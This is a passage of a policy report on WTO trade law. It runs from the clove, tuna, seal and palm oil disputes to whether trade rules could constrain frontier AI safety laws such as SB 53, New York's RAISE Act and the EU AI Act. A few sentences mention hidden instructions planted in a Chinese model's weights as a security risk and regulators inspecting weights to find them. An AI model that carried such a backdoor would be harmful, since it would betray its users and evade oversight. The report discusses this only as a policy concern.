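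The United States also lost on timing. The TBT Agreement requires a "reasonable interval" between publishing a regulation and enforcing it, so that foreign producers can adapt. WTO members had agreed in 2001 that this normally means at least six months, and Congress had allowed three. A government can justify a shorter interval, but the United States did not.

### How the case ended

Indonesia and the United States agreed that the United States would comply by 24 July 2013. When the deadline passed, the United States still banned clove cigarettes while allowing the sale of menthol ones. Indonesia asked permission to retaliate with trade restrictions worth $42.9 million, and the United States objected, which sent the request to arbitration.

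In its *U.S. Opening Statement* (2014), the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) told the arbitrators that the United States had already complied in full, and that no reasonable way of complying would have weakened the ban. It also disputed the amount of retaliation Indonesia sought. According to USTR's *Executive Summary of U.S. Opening Statement* (2014), Indonesia wanted the figure to reflect the ban's effect on its whole economy, to put pressure on the United States. The United States replied that WTO rules allow retaliation only up to a level "equivalent" to the trade harm.

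The governments settled on 3 October 2014, so the arbitrators never ruled. Under USTR's *Memorandum of Understanding*, Indonesia gave up its request to retaliate. The United States promised not to discriminate arbitrarily against Indonesian cigars and cigarillos in a forthcoming FDA rule, and to give favourable consideration to lowering tariffs on Indonesian car wiring. It also agreed not to challenge Indonesia's restrictions on exporting mineral ores, as long as Indonesia did not change how it applied them. The settlement did not require the United States to change how it treated clove or menthol cigarettes.

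The World Economic Forum's *Does settling trade disputes always solve the problem?* (2014) criticised the clove settlement as a deal at other countries' expense. WTO rules allow compensation only as a temporary measure until a country removes the offending rule, and a settlement must not harm other members. Countries that bought Indonesian ore had gained nothing from the clove case, and with the settlement they lost a powerful ally against Indonesia's export restrictions.

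The FDA did propose a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, and received 175,000 comments in three months. According to The Examination, Rutgers University researchers found that 97 percent were form letters opposing the ban, nearly half of them with wording from campaigns run by Altria, the parent of Philip Morris, or by Reynolds. The Biden administration postponed the ban indefinitely in April 2024, and the government dropped it the following year. The distinction that the judges rejected in 2012 is still in place more than fourteen years later.

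### Matching the rule to the danger

Later in 2012, the Appellate Body applied the same test to American labels for "dolphin-safe" tuna. In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and Mexican boats caught the fish by chasing dolphins and surrounding both with a net. The United States reasonably refused the label to tuna caught this way, because the method can kill dolphins. But other methods in other oceans kill dolphins too, and boats there could use the label without certifying that no dolphin had died. The judges found that the United States had not "calibrated" its conditions to the risk in each place.

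The United States eventually won by making the rules stricter for everyone else. In 2016 it tied the paperwork for each fishery to the danger that dolphins faced there, and the Appellate Body accepted this in December 2018. By then, Mexico had won permission to retaliate by $163 million a year, and more than ten years had passed since its original complaint. Matching requirements to risk is useful for any regulator that treats suppliers differently, because it shifts the argument from favouritism to how risk is measured.

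The tuna case also made the distinction between voluntary and mandatory rules less clear. Anyone could sell tuna in the United States without a label, but the Appellate Body still classed the labelling scheme as a technical regulation, which is a mandatory rule, because the law set the only conditions under which a seller could make any claim about dolphins.

### Burdens that do not serve the aim

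Canada and Mexico challenged American labels showing where cattle and pigs had been born, raised and slaughtered. The judges accepted that shoppers might want this information. To supply it, slaughterhouses had to track the origin of every animal, and the cheapest way to do so was to buy only American ones. The law therefore put imports at a disadvantage, even though its text treated meat from every country alike.

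Much of the information from this tracking never reached shoppers. Restaurants and makers of processed food did not have to label their meat, and the permitted labels were often too vague to show where an animal came from. The Appellate Body ruled in 2012 that the record-keeping was out of proportion to the information consumers received, so the goal of informing them could not fully explain the harm to imports. The same reasoning would count against a safety rule that required extensive documents no regulator or customer used.

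The United States responded with more detailed labels, which increased the burden, and it lost again in 2015. That December, arbitrators let Canada and Mexico retaliate by a total of about $1 billion a year, and Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork within two weeks. Indonesia lacked that leverage in the cloves dispute, where its claim was $42.9 million.

### International standards

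WTO judges decided a dispute over sardines under Article 2.4 in 2002. The EU allowed sellers to use the name "sardines" only for *Sardina pilchardus*, a fish found mainly around European coasts. Peru exported a related species from the Pacific. An international food standard reserved the plain word "sardines" for the European fish but let sellers call other species sardines if they added a country, region or species name, as in "Pacific sardines".

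The EU said that this would confuse European shoppers. The Appellate Body held that Peru had to prove that the international standard would work, and had done so, since buyers can tell from a label reading "Pacific sardines" which fish is in the tin. The EU changed its rule the next year. Preventing confusion was a legitimate aim, but a more precise label would have achieved it without barring a competitor from using the name.

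The ruling gives whoever writes international standards a lot of influence, which the tuna case limited somewhat. In that case, the Appellate Body rejected the argument that the United States should follow the dolphin standard of a regional fishing agreement. It held that the standard was not international because countries could join the agreement only by invitation. A body's standards count under Article 2.4 only if membership is open to the relevant authorities of every WTO member, so a standard that a few governments or companies agree among themselves would not qualify.

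### Exceptions that favour one group

In 2009 the EU banned products made from seals, mainly because Europeans objected to the cruelty of commercial hunting. It exempted products from seals hunted by Inuit and other indigenous communities. Canada and Norway complained, and the Appellate Body ruled in 2014.

The judges decided that the ban was not a technical regulation, largely because it depended on who had hunted the seal and why, rather than on the product's characteristics. They therefore applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's basic treaty on goods. The GATT also forbids discrimination, but it allows exceptions for measures necessary to protect public morals if a government does not apply them arbitrarily. The judges found that the ban itself was necessary for that purpose.

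The judges ruled against the indigenous exception. Nearly all of Greenland's seal products qualified for it, although some of the hunting there closely resembled the commercial hunting that Europeans found cruel. Canadian Inuit were also entitled to use it but hardly benefited, and the EU had done too little to help them. As with Mattel's laboratories, who could use the exception in practice mattered more than whether its wording was fair. The EU tightened the exception in 2015.

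### A strict rule upheld

Since December 2012, Australia has required tobacco companies to sell cigarettes in drab brown packs without logos, with brand names in a standard typeface. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia argued that this restricted trade more than necessary. They said Australia could have raised taxes or the minimum age for buying tobacco instead.

A panel rejected the complaints in 2018, and the Appellate Body upheld the result in June 2020. The evidence showed that plain packs, together with larger health warnings, helped reduce smoking. The complaining governments had not shown that any alternative would achieve as much. Australia already had other anti-smoking policies and could have strengthened them without giving up plain packs.

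Australia had also avoided the American mistake of exempting a category of cigarette that its own companies sold. The rule's strictness did not count against it. Plain packs may well make it harder for a new brand to attract attention, which would help the brands that smokers already know. But a new Australian brand would have the same trouble as a new Honduran one, and the judges were ruling on trade, not on whether the rule favored established brands.

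### Rules that go out of date

The most recent of these disputes concerned palm oil. The EU counts biofuels towards its renewable-energy targets, but growing crops for fuel can push farming into forests and peatland, which releases carbon. The EU therefore decided that by 2030 it would phase out support for fuels from crops with a high risk of causing this. Only palm oil met its criteria for high risk. Nearly all of the EU's palm oil came from abroad, while European farmers grow rapeseed, which also makes biofuel.

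Panels ruled in March 2024 on a complaint from Malaysia and in January 2025 on one from Indonesia. They accepted that the EU could treat crops differently according to their effects on land. But the EU had failed to review its data on time, so it could not be sure that the distinction still matched the facts. It had also badly designed and run the certification scheme that should have let individual producers prove that their palm oil did not add to these effects. These defects made the treatment discriminatory.

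A fair distinction can become unfair if regulators don't review it. Regulators who use a rough proxy for danger have to keep checking that it is accurate, and suppliers need a workable way to show that it is wrong for their own products.

### What the judges do not examine

In the clove ruling, the Appellate Body relied on market shares and the design of the law, and said very little about why Congress spared menthol. Indonesia had argued that the exemption came from a political compromise with the American tobacco industry, which was largely true. WTO judges usually draw their conclusions from what a measure does and from what they call its "revealing structure".

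WTO judges have good reason not to rule on a legislature's motives. Hundreds of legislators voted for the tobacco law, some to save lives and others to protect tobacco farmers, and no court could reduce that to a single motive. But a legislature that wanted to exclude a foreign company could still do so lawfully under the WTO's tests. It could find a genuine danger in the company's product and regulate every product with that danger, foreign or domestic, and the resulting rule might also be a good one.

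Companies cannot bring WTO cases, so a foreign developer would first have to persuade its own government to take up the complaint. A start-up that objects to its own country's rules has no WTO claim.

Winning a case doesn't compensate exporters for past losses, either. If an unlawful rule costs an exporter $10 million a year and the government repeals it after six years, the exporter recovers none of the $60 million. Retaliation doesn't repay the exporter, because the complaining government only restricts other imports, often from an industry unrelated to the dispute. A country can therefore gain several years of protection from a rule it expects to be found unlawful, and those years may be all that matters to a young company.

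### Appeals in late 2026

The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case. The United States blocked new appointments until too few remained, and the body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. It still finished the plain packaging case because its members had already heard the arguments. Panels still issue rulings, but a government that loses can appeal, and the ruling then has no legal force because no one can hear the appeal.

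In 2014, the United States agreed not to challenge Indonesia's restrictions on ore exports. The EU challenged a later Indonesian ban on exporting nickel ore and won before a panel in November 2022. Indonesia appealed the following month, and the case stopped there.

On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records this as the 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again. It maintains that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) follows the reform talks, which have been going on since 2022. In October 2026, members discussed making panel rulings final, which would end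 appeals.

Some governments have worked around the empty Appellate Body by joining the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose members agree to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. The EU, China and Japan take part, so a Chinese complaint about a European rule could still end in a binding decision. The United States has not joined, so if China won a panel ruling against an American rule, the US government could appeal and leave the case undecided for as long as the Appellate Body has no members.

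## Can trade law be applied to AI models?

The TBT Agreement covers only physical goods, such as those in the disputes over cigarettes, tuna and palm oil. An AI model is a file of numbers, and many customers use one without receiving a copy. If a model is a service, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies instead, and governments have generally promised foreign suppliers much less under it.

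### Goods, services and files

When a manufacturer builds a model into a car or a robot, the model crosses the border as part of a product. Sekine, in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, considers it uncontroversial that trade rules on goods apply. A safety rule for the robot's software would then have to pass the same tests as a rule for its brakes.

A company that sells access to a model over the internet resembles a consultant who sends answers to clients abroad, so Sekine would apply the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS).

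Downloaded weights are the hardest case. A hard drive full of weights would pass through customs as a good, but WTO members have never agreed whether the same file becomes a service when someone downloads it. In 1998 they avoided part of the problem by agreeing not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. That agreement has now lapsed, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

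The EU has acted as if both the GATS and the TBT Agreement might apply. Sekine counts it among the governments that would use the GATS even for services that could be delivered on a physical medium, yet the EU notified its AI Act to the committee that oversees the TBT Agreement. But a government that notifies a rule concedes little about whether the agreement covers it. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, reports that China once told the committee it had notified a data rule only "to show good will".

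With open-weight models, it can be unclear who is trading. If an American cloud company runs a Chinese model for American customers, the seller is American. MacCarthy's proposal to stop cloud companies from hosting models that fail a safety review could therefore hurt a Chinese developer that had given its weights away and sold nothing in the United States. China could argue that the rule still put a Chinese product at a disadvantage. But retaliation has to match the trade lost, which is hard to calculate for a free download.

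Even if weights are goods, the TBT Agreement's strictest duties apply only if the safety rule is a technical regulation. In the seal case, the Appellate Body required a sufficient link between a production method and the product's characteristics. The first palm oil panel was more lenient, accepting that being "renewable" is a characteristic of a fuel. By that reasoning, a risk level could be a characteristic of a model.

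SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety plan and report accidents. These duties are harder to class as technical regulations because they concern the developer's conduct rather than the model. The TBT Agreement's main tests may therefore not apply to the most common kind of frontier safety rule, whether or not models count as goods.

### What governments have promised on services

Under the GATS, each government lists the services it opens to foreign suppliers. For those services alone, it must give foreign suppliers access to its market and treat them as well as domestic ones. It must also treat suppliers from different foreign countries equally in nearly every service, listed or not. A government that had not listed AI services could therefore favour its own developers over French and Chinese ones, but it would need a justification for treating Chinese developers worse than French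 ones.

Most of these lists date from the 1990s and don't mention AI. A chatbot might still count as "data processing" or "database services", which many governments did list. The best precedent is *US – Gambling*. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, which licensed many online casinos, complained about American laws against remote betting. The American list didn't mention gambling, but it included "other recreational services (except sporting)". The Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that this phrase covered gambling, although the United States said it had never intended to open that market.

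The panel in that case also relied on technological neutrality, the principle that a promise covers a service however the supplier delivers it. Lachmann notes that the principle has withstood the Appellate Body's scrutiny. In 2009 the Appellate Body similarly held that a Chinese promise on distributing sound recordings covered distribution over the internet. A government therefore can't assume that its old promises exclude chatbots.

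The betting laws applied to Americans too, but the Appellate Body held that a complete ban on remote supply amounted to a quota of zero, which the market access rules forbid. For AI, this means a ban on a listed service can break the GATS even if it doesn't discriminate, but a testing requirement that any supplier can meet is not a quota.

The United States still nearly won, because the GATS allows measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order, and the Appellate Body accepted that the betting laws were necessary. Its defence failed because another US law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. Like the menthol exemption, that law spared a domestic business that raised the same concern.

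In 2007 arbitrators set the permitted retaliation at $21 million a year, and the United States began withdrawing its promise on gambling. The GATS allows this if the government compensates the members affected. A government that found its data processing promise covered chatbots could do the same, though the compensation might be expensive.

The GATS also leaves a rule's public purpose until later in the argument. Judges consider that purpose under the TBT Agreement when they decide whether a rule discriminates, but under the GATS they look only at the rule's effect on competition, as the Appellate Body confirmed in 2016 in a dispute over Argentine financial rules. The government then has to justify any discrimination with one of the reasons the treaty lists. These include protecting human life and protecting public morals, and Sekine suggests that protecting fundamental rights could count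 as the latter.

Proving that a rule is necessary would be harder. Judges weigh the importance of the rule's aim, along with much the same factors as under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, including how much the rule contributes to that aim. A government can't measure how many disasters a frontier safety rule has prevented if none has ever happened. But in a 2007 case about Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres, the Appellate Body accepted that a government could rely on well-supported reasoning instead of measured results.

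### The EU AI Act

Two scholars have applied these rules to the EU AI Act. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, examined the Act's bans on certain AI systems, such as those that manipulate vulnerable groups or give people "social scores". Soprana found that the bans might conflict with both treaties because they could restrict access to the European market and discriminate between competing AI products.

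The conflict is only a possibility, and it concerns provisions that have little to do with frontier safety. The EU's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models are not bans, so the zero-quota argument would apply only if a regulator took a model off the market.

Soprana also points out that it is hard to decide which AI products are alike. Suppose one chatbot explains how to make a dangerous virus and another refuses, but both write code equally well. They compete for the same customers, so under the reasoning in the clove case they would probably be like products. The difference in danger could still justify treating them differently, but only at a later stage of the legal analysis.

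Sekine reviews the GATS provisions and concludes that the AI Act could comply with them. For example, the Act's requirement for effective human oversight of high-risk systems could count as a technical standard for a service. Such standards must not be more burdensome than necessary to ensure the service's quality. That test fits frontier safety poorly, because a model can provide a high-quality service to a customer while helping that customer hurt someone else. A government would then need to justify its safety rules under the exception for protecting human life.

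This dependence on exceptions is one reason Sekine doubts that WTO rules suit AI. Sekine says they lead to "black-or-white thinking", and governments signed the GATS in 1994, long before today's models existed. The criticism about black-or-white thinking seems less fair to the TBT Agreement, under which judges accepted the EU's distinction between biofuels but rejected the way the EU ran the scheme.

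Sekine would prefer new rules in smaller trade agreements, but the rules in such agreements are weak so far. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore has an article on AI, but it only commits them to "endeavour" to promote frameworks for trusted and safe use. A foreign developer could hardly use that to overturn a safety rule.

### Complaints without judges

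The TBT Agreement requires governments to notify other members of many draft rules. Those members can then raise a "specific trade concern" in committee, where they question the rule and the government responds, but nobody decides who is right. A dispute begins when a government formally requests consultations, and it may end with a panel's ruling.

By June 2025, governments had notified about 500 measures on digital products, including medical software, self-driving vehicles and AI. The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, and China raised a concern in March 2022. China initially made eight points, including requests that the EU narrow the definition of AI and drop regulators' right to see source code. It later questioned the testing procedures and the size of the fines.

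The EU replied that its definition of AI built on one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. It added that regulators would need to give reasons before demanding source code, and that the fines were modelled on those in the GDPR. China eventually stopped asking for a new definition, even though the EU had kept its definition broad. Lachmann concludes that the EU was explaining its law to other governments rather than accepting their suggestions.

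Lachmann counted 47 concerns about digital products raised in the committee by the summer of 2025, more than half of them since 2020. All but one involved China, the EU or the United States. China raised 14 of the 16 concerns about European measures. Only three concerns were about US measures, and the most important were Chinese complaints about security measures against Chinese suppliers.

Some of these exchanges have become routine. By November 2025, governments had raised one concern about China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times and another about its Encryption Law 27 times, and China had shown no sign of changing either law. Lachmann thinks repetition can still be useful because it keeps pressure on the other government and satisfies companies at home without the cost of a lawsuit.

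No concern about digital trade had turned into a dispute by the end of 2025, and no AI safety rule appears to have reached a WTO panel since. The lack of cases doesn't show that the rules are lawful. Lachmann suggests governments may hold back from bringing cases partly because an appeal would leave a case undecided, and partly because they may want similar rules themselves. Only 11 of the 57 disputes that had invoked the TBT Agreement had led to findings under it.

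In June 2026, China also objected in the WTO's services council to a draft EU law that would let the EU exclude "high-risk suppliers" from sensitive sectors because of their country of origin (Kanth, 2026, *WTO: China slams EU's revised Cybersecurity Act*). China called this disguised protectionism and said it broke European promises on data processing and database services. The draft law isn't an AI safety rule, but a Chinese company selling access to a model could ask its government to make the same argument.

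### The national security exception

A government that excludes foreign models may never have to show that its rule is necessary or even-handed, because trade law has a national security exception. The GATT, which covers goods, allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". *The National Security Exception at the WTO* (Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis) notes that the GATS has a similar exception, and that every WTO dispute over these exceptions so far has been about the words on war and emergency.

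The TBT Agreement has no security exception like the GATT's, although it lists national security among the legitimate objectives of a technical regulation. According to Lachmann, India argued that some of its technology rules fell outside the agreement because they served a security purpose, and the United States pointed to that list in response. On that view, a government would still have to show that its rule was no more restrictive than necessary. It's unsettled whether the GATT's exception would justify a rule that failed this test.

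The first ruling on the exception came in April 2019. Russia had restricted road and rail shipments of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and it argued that no panel could review a security measure. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a post on a trade law blog, quotes the main passages of the ruling. The panel decided that it could check whether an emergency existed. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Relations between Russia and Ukraine had met that definition since 2014.

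The panel mostly let Russia decide what its security required, but said that governments must act in good faith. A government can't relabel a commercial interest as a security interest. It has to explain what security interest it is protecting, in more detail the less the emergency resembles war, and its measure must at least be a plausible way to protect that interest. Russia passed this undemanding test and won.

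Saudi Arabia passed only part of this test the next year. It had cut ties with Qatar, and a panel accepted that there was an emergency. The panel found that stopping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers was plausibly connected to Saudi security, because it kept Saudis from dealing with Qataris. It found no such connection for Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a pirate service that was stealing the broadcaster's programmes.

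In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The United States had cited global excess steelmaking capacity, but *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232 Tariffs* (2022) recounts that the panels did not accept this as an emergency. Alexander (2023), in *The 2022 U.S. Steel/Aluminum Tariff Ruling*, argues that the rulings put an end to the idea that a government can invoke the security exception whenever it likes. Another panel that month rejected the United States' security defence of its labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong. It found that relations had not deteriorated far enough, partly because the two sides were still cooperating in other areas.

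If the United States banned all Chinese AI models and China complained, the United States would first have to show an emergency, not just ordinary rivalry. Its best evidence would be something like the Volt Typhoon hacking campaign. China would answer that the two countries still trade in most other things.

If the panel accepted that there was an emergency, it would ask whether the ban was a plausible response. A ban on Chinese models in power stations would pass easily. A ban on every use might also pass, because a hidden instruction in a model's weights could do harm in many places and the panel would not ask whether a narrower ban would work as well.

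The United States could still fail the good faith test. If officials had justified the ban by complaining about distillation, the ban would look like a way to protect American companies from copying. An exemption for American products built on the same Chinese weights would be even harder to explain, because those products might still contain any hidden instruction.

Narrower bans could avoid these problems. The main GATS duties don't apply to a government's own purchases, so a ban limited to government offices would probably not need the exception. A ban on Chinese models for military contractors might fall under the exception's clause on military supplies, which doesn't require an emergency.

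The US government rejects this kind of review. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) quotes a March 2026 proposal under which a panel would only note that a government had invoked the exception. The Biden administration had wanted a similar limit, but suggested letting the injured country claim compensation for lost trade without proving that anyone had broken a rule. That would make a government pay for a protectionist ban without requiring judges to assess its security concerns. The March proposal, as quoted, does not mention such claims.

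Even without that change, the rulings on steel and Hong Kong don't bind the United States, because it appealed them to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeals. In January 2026 a panel ruled for China against American clean-energy tax credits. ASIL's *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* reports that the United States defended the credits only on grounds of public morals, not security. The United States appealed that ruling too, on 24 February, according to South Centre's *The IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026).

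### Can regulators demand to see the code?

Some trade agreements outside the WTO limit what a regulator may inspect. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada and Britain, bars governments from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of selling its software. The ban covers mass-market software but not software for critical infrastructure. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has a similar clause that also protects algorithms.

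Governments wrote these source code clauses to stop other governments from forcing companies to hand over trade secrets. The clauses could also hinder safety inspections, but most current frontier rules would not conflict with them, because a regulator can read a safety plan or test how a model responds to dangerous requests without seeing any code. It is unclear whether the clauses protect weights, which are produced by training rather than written by programmers. A regulator looking for a hidden instruction might need the weights more than the code.

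The North American agreement lets a regulator obtain source code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as it prevents leaks. An inspector could use this provision after an accident. A law requiring every developer to hand over its code before each release would be harder to defend, because a routine demand doesn't fit the word "specific" well. The government could still try to justify the law under the agreement's exceptions for protecting life or security. The CPTPP has similar general exceptions, and the EU's agreement with Britain expressly extends its exceptions to certification procedures.

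The EU AI Act might satisfy such clauses because it lets regulators see a high-risk system's source code only if they give reasons and other checks have proved insufficient. Negotiators also tried to include a source code clause in a new e-commerce agreement among WTO members, but the United States withdrew its support in 2023, saying it wanted room to regulate technology companies at home. The text negotiators settled on in 2024 omitted the clause.

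China belongs to neither the CPTPP nor the North American agreement, so DeepSeek could not use their clauses to resist an American inspector. An American developer could ask its government to invoke the North American clause against Canada or Mexico.

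## Whom the AI rules cover and what compliance costs

Frontier AI safety laws cover very few companies, and only those companies face higher costs. California, New York and the European Union all first look at how much computation was used to train a model. They differ on whether a developer must also be rich before the expensive duties apply, and this matters more to a challenger than almost anything else in the laws.

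### California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its lower tier covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The upper tier covers developers that, together with any companies under common control, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

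Small frontier developers, which make up the lower tier, have few duties. They must report serious incidents and publish a short notice with each new model, with details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Most developers would put nearly all of these details on a product page anyway. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a small one that ignored these duties would face no fine under SB 53 itself.

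Large developers do most of the compliance work. In addition to the safety plan and the published risk summaries, they normally send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from using their own models internally. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales.

According to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million in response to opponents, and also dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Dropping the audits helped every large developer, but the higher threshold helped a company with $300 million in sales and not OpenAI or Google. An incumbent seeking protection would want the rules to cover smaller rivals too.

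The rules also seem not to cover a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", so the original developer's training run should not count toward the start-up's total.

### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies the two thresholds and most of the duties in California's law, but developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for large developers rise to $3 million after the first violation. Academic research at the state's accredited universities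 is exempt.

Before developing or operating a frontier model in New York, a large developer must also file a statement naming its main owners and pay a "pro rata" share of its regulator's costs. The Act doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. Suppose the regulator costs $10 million a year and five companies file, four with revenue of $10 billion and one with revenue of $500 million. Equal shares would cost the smallest company $2 million, while shares based on revenue would cost it about $120,000. The method of dividing the costs could therefore matter more to that company than a fine.

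### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and has no revenue test. The European AI Office can add a smaller model that it considers dangerous or exempt a larger one. A developer whose model is above the threshold must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

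Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount is harsher on small companies. For a developer with an annual turnover of €50 million, it equals 30 percent of turnover, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it must prove compliance another way and may face more requests for information. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days with the model before release.

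A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its new model is as safe as one already known to be safe or, as CSIS notes, if the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators. An incumbent releasing its tenth model is more likely to have a suitable earlier model to compare it with than an entrant releasing its first. The first exception probably helps incumbents more than any other part of the Code, although it also saves effort on tests that would reveal little.

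| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | Usually required of Code signatories |
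| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Exemption for open weights | None | None | None above the threshold |

### Which companies are over the line

Kodama and Chen name OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as companies covered by both the Californian and European rules. CSIS lists only xAI and OpenAI for California. It relies on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 put three models, Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, above 10^26 operations. Developers rarely publish how much computation they use, so outsiders have to guess. All three models date from 2025, and Google and Anthropic have very likely crossed that threshold since.

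*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says California still has to decide which companies the law covers. New York may settle part of the question in 2027, when its regulator must publish a list of the large developers that have filed.

The EU threshold covers more companies. CSIS counts around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and their developers include companies much smaller than Google. The French company Mistral is probably one of them, which would be some evidence against the view that the EU wrote these duties to shield European developers.

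### The federal bills

All three main bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a company would have to comply with those too.

The FRONTIER Act began in June 2026 as part of a 269-page discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million. A laboratory with no revenue would therefore have had no duties under the draft, although it has light ones in California.

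The version introduced in July had tiers based on the developer's size. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), a "very large" developer would have to hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, a harder test than the Illinois audit. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

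Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, the licensing bill, on 3 December 2026 (Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. According to CSIS, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let the government test their models before release. A licence would change less for these companies than for a newcomer that has never dealt with the government's testers.

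The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the bills. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced it on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Most of these provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

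The draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve. The effect on competition would depend on how the regulator set the limit. If a leader scores 100 on a capability test, a follower scores 50, and each may improve by 10 percent a year, they can reach 110 and 55 after a year, and the gap grows from 50 points to 55. If the regulator instead capped every company at 110, the follower could catch up.

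Developers may face some of these costs even without an act of Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

Massachusetts bill S. 2630 uses California's thresholds and, according to CSIS, leaves outside evaluation optional. If compulsory evaluations cost $1 million each, a developer would pay $3 million a year for one every four months, compared with $1 million for an annual audit like the one in Illinois. But developers release models so often that an annual audit might come after several were already on sale.

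### Estimates of the cost

In December 2023, as negotiators were settling the EU AI Act, the nonprofit The Future Society estimated that compliance would cost 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model, or $70,000 to $1.34 million for a $100 million model. The group had an interest in a low number because it wanted the Act to cover the most capable models. The estimate also predates the Code of Practice, so it could not include the cost of the Code's final requirements and is now mainly of historical interest.

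Studies of other rules have produced much larger estimates. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation estimated that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a small company with one high-risk product could pay up to €400,000. The center belongs to a think tank partly funded by technology companies. Its estimates covered AI for sensitive uses such as hiring and lending, and the €400,000 figure was for a company that had to build a quality management system from scratch. The Commission's draft at that time contained no duties for frontier models, so these estimates do not measure the cost of complying with SB 53.

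Complying with these duties might cost a large developer about $5 million a year. This assumes it employs five people at $400,000 a year each to write the safety plan, assess risks and file reports, and spends $1.5 million on running tests, $1 million on outside evaluators and $500,000 on lawyers. These numbers are all guesses, and the true cost could be several times higher or lower.

The added cost is even less certain because it depends on what the developer was doing before. One that already had the staff, tests and evaluators would newly spend only the $500,000 for lawyers, while one that had done no safety testing would newly spend the whole $5 million. That gap favours incumbents, but part of it is money the second developer had saved by not checking whether its model was dangerous.

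### The same $5 million at different sizes

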